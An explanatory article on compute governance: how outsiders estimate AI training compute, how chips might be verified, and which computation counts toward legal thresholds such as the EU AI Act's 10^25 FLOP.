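# University research on chip-level verification and training-compute accounting for AI governance

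## Why governments want to measure and verify AI computing power

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", that it needs. Governments already restrict exports of the specialised processors that AI developers use, and they attach legal duties to models whose training took more than a fixed amount of computation. To enforce these rules, officials need to know things they cannot see from outside, such as how much computation went into a model, what the processors in a data centre are doing, and which country a given processor is in. Since 2023, researchers at universities, non-profit institutes and AI companies have been working out ways to establish such facts, ideally without forcing developers to reveal trade secrets.

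### How developers train a large model

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. Training sets the weights. To train a language model, software takes a stretch of text, predicts what comes next, measures the error (the "loss"), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over and over with more text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor on a very large body of data.

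No single processor can train a large model in a reasonable time, so developers split the work among many AI chips, which are specialised data-centre processors such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory and constantly exchanges partial results with other chips, so the links between them matter nearly as much as their arithmetic speed. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, written at Harvard University, wrote that training usually takes hundreds or thousands of linked chips running for weeks or months. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, gave more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses.

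Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is an addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP is often confused with FLOP/s, which measures speed in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip. The A100 has a processing speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI law, a developer would need about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 A100s running for ten weeks. Real runs take longer because chips rarely sustain their top speed.

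Developers first pre-train a model on large amounts of data, which takes a long time. They then post-train it by fine-tuning it on smaller, chosen datasets and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces behavior that scores well. In 2024, Heim and Koessler could treat post-training compute as negligible, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding a small robotics model. But they cite estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

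### Why compute became a stand-in for capability

In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, working with OpenAI, reported that a language model's loss falls predictably as training compute grows. The relation, known as a scaling law, is roughly a power law, $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is the loss, $C$ the compute and $\alpha$ a small positive number, so each doubling of compute cuts the loss by about the same fraction. In 2022 a DeepMind team revised these laws, testing its results with a model called Chinchilla, and still found strong returns to scale. Scaling laws predict loss, though, which is only a rough guide to any particular skill. An ability that matters to a regulator, such as finding security holes in software, can appear quite suddenly while the loss declines smoothly.

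Developers spent heavily on the basis of these laws. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training compute of notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so the rest of the growth came from buying more chips. According to O'Gara and colleagues, GPT-4 took roughly a million times as much compute as the first GPT model, from 2018. The expansion continues, though more slowly. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in its *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

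How far does compute still track capability? Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, observed that AI laws mostly assume that larger pre-training runs are the road to more capable models, and warned that pre-training might be "hitting a wall" while companies turned to other methods. The wall has not appeared. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, from the evaluation organisation METR, looked at 13 OpenAI models and found that a logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. (Better algorithms lower the loss too, so the curve alone cannot settle how much of this was compute.)

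AI developers have also turned to methods other than pre-training to improve their models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 against 149. The test set-ups differed, so the gaps are approximate. They still suggest that reinforcement learning is a second way to improve ability, which a count of pre-training compute would leave out.

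Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the 2020 paper and later co-founded Anthropic, now say much the same. Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), according to Radar Digital, that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set performance records. McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Where to set the threshold and which computation counts toward it remain in dispute.

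Compute still has one advantage over any test of ability, because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler base much of their case on this. They want to use compute as a cheap, early filter to pick out the models worth a closer look, and evaluations of the finished model to decide what precautions its developer must take.

### Why chips and not data or code

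The field's founding survey, by Sastry and colleagues, is only partly university work. Its nineteen authors include researchers from Cambridge, Oxford, Toronto, Montreal, Harvard and Georgetown, but five had an OpenAI affiliation. Of the three corresponding authors, Haydn Belfield was at Cambridge, Girish Sastry at OpenAI and Lennart Heim at GovAI.

The argument for measuring compute starts from the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and once they are public nobody can recall them. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. But a chip is a physical object, so two developers cannot use it at once, and its owner can cut off a user by unplugging it.

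Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. An H100 peaks at around 10^15 FLOP/s, so a cluster that size would take about two months to reach 10^26 FLOP, running nonstop at top speed. It needs a large building and an unusual supply of electricity, which requires permits. A determined state could put one underground at a higher cost, though nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer when the survey came out. Chips are also easier to measure than the talent of a research staff, because they are easy to count and their speed, memory and communication bandwidth are published.

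Few firms make advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues report that TSMC of Taiwan held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, with Samsung holding the rest. TSMC in turn depended on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, but of these figures, that one is now the most out of date as a description of AI chips in general. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts shipments of Google's TPUs through its partner Broadcom at about 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, with computing power equal to 2 million H100s, double that of the quarter before. TSMC has manufactured Google's chips too, so the supply chain is more concentrated in manufacturing than in design. China is building its own supply chain. Huawei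 runs a data centre in Inner Mongolia on its own Ascend chips, with an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

In most industries governments regulate the use of the product, but Sastry and colleagues argue for watching the training of AI models, because a finished model is as easy to copy as any other file. It can be stolen, and a few dozen chips may be enough to run it, so a government regulating its use would have to find every copy. Training is easier to monitor because it happens once, in a few places, on equipment too big to overlook.

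They also describe the risks. Reports on compute would be a target for spies. Some dangerous models, especially narrow ones for biology or military use, need little compute and would go undetected. Licensing large amounts of compute could shut out new competitors and concentrate power. The authors suggest exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, and they disagree widely about which of their own example policies would be desirable.

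### The rules that depend on measurement

These are the main rules that made measurement a practical matter:

- **October 2022 and October 2023, US export controls.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, prohibited sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI on 7 October 2022 and updated the rules on 17 October 2023. The controls apply to chips by their technical specifications, with exceptions for consumer products such as gaming cards. To enforce them, BIS has to know where chips end up.
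- **October 2023, US Executive Order 14110.** President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences, and to share safety-test results. It also covered the possession of any linked cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed would pass the 10^26 mark in under twelve days. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, no publicly known model had reached 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
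- **August 2024, the EU AI Act.** A general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.
- **September 2025, California's SB 53.** The state's law on frontier AI transparency uses 10^26 operations to define the models it covers. Anthropic supported the bill, and McCandlish, in IT之家's report, says the company regarded that number as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

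The thresholds are simple to write down, but none of them includes a method for officials to check a developer's compute figure. Developers have obvious reasons to prefer a figure just under the threshold.

### The Prover, the Verifier and four tasks

A government that knows where every data centre is still cannot tell what happens inside. Shavit points out that training a helpful model and training a criminal one take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Shavit compares this to uranium, which the same types of centrifuge can turn into fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, depending on how long they run and how they are configured. States still agreed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 to let inspectors check.

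Shavit's terms remain in use. The Prover is the party that must show it followed a rule, usually a company or state that trains models. The Verifier checks compliance and may ask the Prover for records or access to chips. Shavit assumes the Prover is willing to cheat only if it can still appear compliant. This is a sensible middle case, since inspection is unnecessary if the Prover is honest or breaks the rule openly. The two parties may be a regulator and a company within one country, where the law can compel record-keeping and punish fraud. They may also be rival states, in which case the Verifier has to account for government hackers and tampered hardware. In both cases, verification must not require the Prover to reveal its weights, training data or methods, which makes the engineering hard.

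Provers may also benefit. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if regulators could reliably see what exported chips were doing, they would have less reason to extend export controls to more countries, and chipmakers could sell to more customers. They concede that governments would need very high confidence before lifting any existing controls.

Research on the problem falls into four tasks. The first is to estimate a model's training compute from public clues, without the developer's help. The second is to check the figure that a developer or cloud company reports. The third, checking what chips do, is harder. Proposals range from logging activity inside each chip to analysing patterns of power use across a whole data centre. Many are hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip or its firmware (its lowest-level software) that report on or limit the chip's use. The fourth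 is to find out where a chip is, which matters for export controls because investigators have found evidence of large-scale smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, is about locating chips.

Monitoring could miss the training of a modest model, because hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use when Shavit wrote, and many lacked the security features that monitoring would need. O'Gara and colleagues argue that work on new hardware functions shouldn't wait for legislation, because such functions take a long time to reach production. A government that wants them in a crisis will have only those that engineers began developing years earlier.

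The main university work comes from policy and governance researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, Shavit at Harvard, a Stanford-led team that scores developers on what they disclose, and hardware-security engineers at six universities. The engineers are at Oregon State, North Carolina State, Maryland, Texas at Dallas, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Radboud University in the Netherlands.

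## Estimating a model's training compute from outside

An outsider can estimate a model's training compute in two ways. One is to calculate how much arithmetic it takes to train a model of that size on the amount of text used. The other is to calculate how much arithmetic the developer's chips could have done in the time they ran. The usual guide to both is Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which took its approach from "AI and Compute", a 2018 OpenAI article by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. Anthropic, which Amodei now runs, announced in December 2026 that outsiders had mostly been overestimating the compute behind its models.

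### Counting the operations

Each round of training has a forward pass, in which the model takes in a token (a word or part of a word) and makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. The forward pass consists almost entirely of multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results, so each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, per token. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its forward pass takes about 2 million FLOP per token.

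The backward pass costs about twice as much. For every layer, the software calculates how the error would change with each of the layer's weights. It also calculates how the error would change with each of the layer's inputs, because the layer before needs that result for its own calculation. Each of these takes roughly as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which makes 4 FLOP per weight. The final step of updating the weights adds very little, because developers usually process a large batch of examples before each update. So for a model with $N$ parameters that processes $D$ tokens in training, the compute $C$ is

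$$C \approx (2 + 4) \times N \times D = 6ND$$

If the model sees the same text twice, those tokens count twice.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and the reference table *Compute FLOPs* lists the published figure as 3.14 × 10^23. The close match is only a weak test of the formula, because OpenAI got its figure from the same kind of count.

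A better check is to count a model's operations layer by layer. Sevilla and colleagues did this for the first transformer, the 2017 Google model whose design most language models still follow, and got about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The model has 213 million parameters and was trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so the short formula, $6ND$, gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is 38% too high. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in the word-embedding tables, which the software looks up without doing arithmetic on them. In a model the size of GPT-3, these tables hold a tiny share of the parameters. The formula also undercounts training on very long texts, because part of the compute used to compare each token with the others in a passage depends on the passage's length and not on the number of parameters.

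Chips carry out a multiplication and an addition as one fused instruction, which manufacturers count as 2 FLOP and some measuring software counts as 1. Mixing the two conventions makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two. Sevilla and colleagues also tried several profilers, programs that measure what a model computes as it runs, and found none that could reliably count a full training run.

### Multiplying chips by time

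The second approach ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

$$C \approx \text{number of chips} \times \text{training time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

The manufacturer's data sheet lists the peak speed. Utilisation, the fraction of that speed the chips sustain, is usually the least reliable part of the estimate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

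Sevilla and colleagues use OpenAI's ImageGPT as their example. OpenAI disclosed that this 2020 image model took about 2,500 V100-days to train, and an Nvidia V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, the training compute is 0.3 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 2,500 × 86,400 seconds = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. They assumed the 30% utilisation. They also had to assume a peak speed, because a chip is faster with less precise numbers and OpenAI had not disclosed which number format it used.

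Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, is a more useful case because Meta published enough to run both methods. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours of training. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) calculates that an H100, with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, can do at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. The run therefore used at most 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the rulebook for its public database of models, gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation for large training runs, which puts Llama between 3.3 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting operations, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure and implies that the chips averaged about 35% of their peak.

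For the few models where they could apply both methods, Sevilla and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. They prefer counting operations where possible because utilisation varies widely. The figures they collected for large language models range from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

### When the inputs are secret

Neither method is difficult when the developer publishes the inputs. Developers of the leading closed models mostly don't, so estimators have to guess each missing number.

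Even a known parameter count can lead to a wrong estimate, because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their parts on any given token. Only the active parameters count toward compute, so the formula becomes $C \approx 6 N_{\text{active}} D$. A forum comment on *My picture of the present in AI* puts the ratio of active to total parameters at roughly 1 to 8 for GPT-4 and 1 to 30 for Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model. By that estimate, using Kimi K2's full parameter count would overstate its training compute about thirtyfold.

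If the number of tokens is secret, estimators often assume that the developer chose it well. The Chinchilla research from DeepMind found that, for a given budget of compute, there is a best ratio of tokens to parameters. If that ratio is $r$, then $D = rN$ and

$$C \approx 6rN^2$$

This estimate needs only the model's size and a guess at $r$. But it squares any error in the size, so overestimating the size by a factor of two overestimates the compute by a factor of four.

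Training cost also gives a rough estimate of compute. In early 2025 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, published a piece that discussed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic then told him that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduced. If Anthropic paid $40 million at $4 per H100-hour and reached 30% utilisation, it used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At $80 million, $2 per H100-hour and 50% utilisation, the estimate is 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Both estimates are consistent with Anthropic's statement, though the second is more than six times the first.

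Company-wide budgets are even less useful. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money also pays for experiments and serving customers, so the total can't be used to isolate the cost of training one model.

Reinforcement learning is probably the hardest part of training compute to estimate from outside. The model generates many attempts at a task, which takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Training on those attempts takes about 6 more FLOP per active parameter per token on each pass. An estimator would need to know how many attempts there were, how long they were, and how many the developer used for training. The published formula for pre-training doesn't help estimate these numbers, and a developer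 can generate as many tokens as it is willing to pay for.

This mattered less when post-training was a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes how OpenAI improved GPT-5 by scaling up post-training instead of pre-training a larger model. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 but took less compute to train, so an outsider who assumed that better models take more compute would have ranked the two incorrectly.

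When a company discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for each of many benchmarks, using models whose training compute is known, and then reads off how much compute the company's model would have needed to get its scores. It checks the curves by leaving out some of the scores and seeing whether the estimates hold up, and it combines the result with whatever it knows about the company's chips.

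A curve relating benchmark scores to training compute overestimates the compute of a company with better algorithms, because that company gets higher scores from the same compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curve only to models of similar efficiency. For leading language models of 2024, it used models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. This works as long as the secretive company's algorithms aren't far ahead of those of the open companies.

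### How Epoch AI reports its uncertainty

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence labels, each of which stands for a 90% confidence interval. The last column below shows these intervals for a hypothetical model with an estimated training compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Label | 90% interval | Typical case | Range for an estimate of 5 × 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | 3 times either way | Developer reports compute, or everything except utilisation | 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 |
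| Likely | 10 times either way | Another detail, such as number format, is missing | 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | Estimator infers chips and training time from indirect reports | 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27 |

GPT-4 is in the Speculative class because Epoch AI had only second-hand reporting on its hardware and training time. The ranges are wide enough that even with a Confident estimate of 5 × 10^25, a regulator can't tell whether the model is above the 10^26 threshold in California's law, though it can tell that the model is above the EU's 10^25. With an estimate of that size in either of the two lower classes, it can't tell whether the model is above either threshold. An official could use an outside estimate to decide which developers to ask, but it would be poor evidence in a dispute over a model near a threshold.

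Estimates get more useful when the question is about many models at once. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, from Sofia University, the University of Sydney and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, estimated the training emissions of 5,227 open models with more than 5,000 downloads each on the Hugging Face platform. They sorted the models into three tiers by how much the developers had disclosed. Where a model's record had gaps, they filled them with patterns from the best-documented tier, and where it had almost nothing they fell back on rough assumptions. They then converted FLOP into electricity and electricity into carbon. Their total was about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000. That's an error of 40%, much narrower than Epoch AI's interval for a single poorly documented model, presumably because many of the individual errors cancel out. (The models are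 open, so this is also an easier job than estimating the closed ones that regulators worry about most.)

Epoch AI's best-known use of its data is the growth trend. Its analysts took models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out, starting in 2018, and fitted an exponential curve. Epoch AI found that training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. They also split the growth into its sources:

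- The number of chips per training run grew 1.69-fold a year.
- Training time grew 1.53-fold.
- The speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold.

Multiplied together, these three growth rates come to about 3.6-fold a year, less than the direct estimate of 4.2, because the missing data differ from model to model. For models with all three numbers, the product grew 4.3-fold a year, close to the direct estimate. Utilisation may also have risen, by about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had figures for only 22 models.

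Epoch AI is an independent institute, but its methods and data have roots in universities. Jaime Sevilla, lead author of the 2022 guide, listed a University of Aberdeen address on *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which assembled compute figures for 123 notable systems. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the guide, also worked at FutureTech, a research group at MIT. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) used compute figures for 151 computer-vision models to estimate how much AI research depends on equipment rather than researchers. They found that it depends on equipment far more than other US science and engineering does.

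### Anthropic's correction

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which gave outsiders something to check their estimates against. According to IT之家, McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. McCandlish also confirmed that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

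But Anthropic did not break the figure down by model. An upper limit on "most" of a year's models can show that estimates were too high but not by how much, and the largest models may have exceeded it. Outsiders cannot check the figure either. Anthropic has some reason to keep its numbers private, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would hurt the company competitively.

The error is in the direction one would expect from these methods. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, anyone who inferred Claude's compute by comparing its test scores with those of other companies' models would have overestimated it. Random errors mostly average out in a growth trend fitted to dozens of models, but if estimators have been overestimating the newest closed models in particular,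 the fitted growth rate is too high as well. McCandlish's statement covers only one company, so the size of this effect across the whole database is unclear.

One estimator replied within hours and showed the working. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov first pointed out that the wording allows for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, to have used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too. The Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 were likely below it. Then Nesov revised the estimate for Opus 4:

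| Assumption | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Computing power needed | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

Putting the first two rows into $C \approx 6rN^2$ gives 3.0 × 10^26 before and 7.3 × 10^25 after. The fourfold drop comes about equally from the smaller model and the lower ratio of tokens to parameters. Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's profit margins on serving customers. To keep those margins plausible with a smaller model, Nesov also had to assume that the chips serving it run at around 40% of capacity, down from 60–70% in the earlier estimate.

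A training run with a quarter of the FLOP still needs half as many chips to finish in the same time if it uses 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic, because an H100 does 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed. Epoch AI counts each operation as one FLOP whatever its format, so two developers following that convention could use the same chips for the same time and report totals that differ by a factor of two.

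Nesov's original guess was off by a factor of four, which is too much for Epoch AI's Confident class but well within its Likely class, so by that standard it was not a bad guess. The revised guess is not much more certain, because Nesov had only an upper limit to work from and many combinations of assumptions would meet it. For example, a model that still had 650 billion active parameters but trained on 39 tokens per parameter would also come in just under 10^26.

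## Deciding which computation counts toward a legal threshold

A developer can truthfully report several different totals for one model's training compute, because much of the computation behind a modern model happens outside its main training run, and some of it is done by other models. A legal threshold therefore needs a rule for which computation counts.

### One model, several totals

A hypothetical developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens. The formula $6ND$ gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The table adds the developer's other activities one at a time.

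| Computation | FLOP | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training on 14 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: the model writes 1 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on them once | 8 × 10^23 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| A reward model of the same size reads and scores those attempts | 2 × 10^23 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| A larger model, with 500 billion active parameters, writes 2 trillion of the 14 trillion pre-training tokens | 2 × 10^24 | 1.14 × 10^25 |
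| A first pre-training run, which the developer abandoned a quarter of the way through | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.35 × 10^25 |
| Training the larger model, on 20 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^25 | 7.35 × 10^25 |

The model crosses 10^25 at the fourth row. Its weights and abilities are the same whichever row the count stops at.

Generating the synthetic data in this example takes about 24% as much compute as pre-training. This is high, but in a 2025 essay written with policy writers at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI put the figure for Microsoft's phi-4 at about 25% and called it a relatively extreme case.

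The last row is the hardest to decide. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", so part of the student's ability comes from the teacher's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Most rules count only the student's run. Adding the teacher's full compute to each student would count the same arithmetic five times if a developer distilled five models from one teacher.

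Models that build on other models raise a similar problem. A developer can merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute, or train someone else's published model further. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model itself if the fine-tuning exceeded a compute level set by a state agency and cost more than $10 million. At the price Heim and Koessler used that year, about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $10 million bought roughly 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A fine-tuning run could therefore have exceeded the EU's threshold for an entire model, 10^25 FLOP, without making the result a covered model under the bill.

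### What the rules include

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, the narrowest option, for three reasons. The scaling laws that justify a compute threshold describe performance as a function of pre-training compute. Fine-tuning used little enough compute to ignore when they wrote. Many companies also fine-tune the same model many times, so re-measuring each version would be a heavy burden. For the calculation, they point to guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. They add that the exact details of the method aren't critical because training runs are growing fourfold a year.

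The second reason has become weaker. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training, the kind of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length, had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon be most of the total. This growth also weakens the first reason, because a good deal of performance no longer comes from the phase that the scaling laws describe. The third reason still holds for outside companies that adapt a model, but not for the original developer, which knows how much compute its own reinforcement learning used.

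The EU's count is broader. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which explains how to read the law, includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. President Biden's executive order of 2023 had no such provision for synthetic data. Epoch AI's own database adds up pre-training and post-training and leaves synthetic data out. Applied to the invented model, the three approaches give:

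| Rule | Includes | Total | Above 10^25? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heim and Koessler | Pre-training | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Epoch AI's database | Pre-training and post-training | 9.2 × 10^24 | No |
| EU AI Act, Recital 111 | Pre-training, post-training and synthetic data | 1.12 × 10^25 | Yes |

Even under the EU's rule, it is disputed whether the reward model's computation counts, because the recital lists only examples. Counting it would not change the outcome in this case.

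Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. How the original's compute is counted therefore matters to other companies too. A modification using 3 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed a third of the invented model's pre-training compute, but not a third of its total under Recital 111.

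*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), by Stephen Casper of MIT and two co-authors, addresses the general problem with seven principles. They are meant to make the accounts harder to game and consistent across companies and countries, without discouraging developers from spending compute on safety. Gaming weakens one of Heim and Koessler's main arguments for using compute, that a developer can't reduce it without making the model worse. That is true of total compute, but under a narrow count a developer can move computation from the student's pre-training to the teacher and keep most of the capability. A broad count prevents this but requires more record-keeping, often about models that the developer trained for other purposes or bought access to.

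### The case for a first filter

Compute is a very crude proxy for risk, according to Heim and Koessler. It correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to trigger only light duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, and make more burdensome duties depend on the test results.

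Regulators in other fields already use size thresholds, even though size doesn't show harm. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users in the Union. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because compute costs money, and it lets a regulator check with cloud providers, which can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's model.

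The AI Act mostly fits this scheme. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will, but it can then argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users and the quality of its training data. So the Commission can, in principle, correct an error in either direction. Heim and Koessler add that most AI rules should not depend on compute. Bias in a hiring tool, for example, comes largely from how an employer uses it.

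### Where compute and capability come apart

Sara Hooker, then at the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that any fixed threshold may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept much of her first point. They reply that she misjudged the purpose of thresholds, which only have to pick out models worth examining, and that regulators can update them. They also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. Their reply works if regulators do update the thresholds and the models worth examining stay near the top of the compute range.

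In *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), Gupta, Walker and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, disputed that second condition. They argued that a relatively small model can match a large one at a task if its developer trains it on sufficiently specific data, so policy should consider the data as well as the model. As a partial answer, Heim and Koessler discuss separate thresholds for particular fields, such as the Biden order's 10^23 for biology, but they are unsure these make sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would catch a great many developers, and there is little research on how such tools scale. The Berkeley group's objection seems to me hard to answer, and a compute filter will miss small specialised models whatever number a legislature picks.

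The first of three further issues in Epoch AI's 2025 essay is that a FLOP spent on reasoning training can add much more capability than a FLOP of pre-training, though a plain sum counts them equally. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, and the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. (OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also spends more compute on each answer.) DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

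The second issue is the uncounted computation in the invented model's table, which was used for teacher models, synthetic data and reward models. The third is that a model's capability also depends on the software and tools it is used with. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model a much better programmer without extra training by giving it tools and access to files.

Epoch AI nevertheless does not reject compute thresholds, for much the same reasons as Heim and Koessler. Its main concern is that the counted part of the compute could shrink until it no longer identifies even which models are at the frontier. Raising or lowering the threshold would not fix this, because the problem is which compute it counts. A broader count would help with the second issue, but it would do little for the first and nothing for the third.

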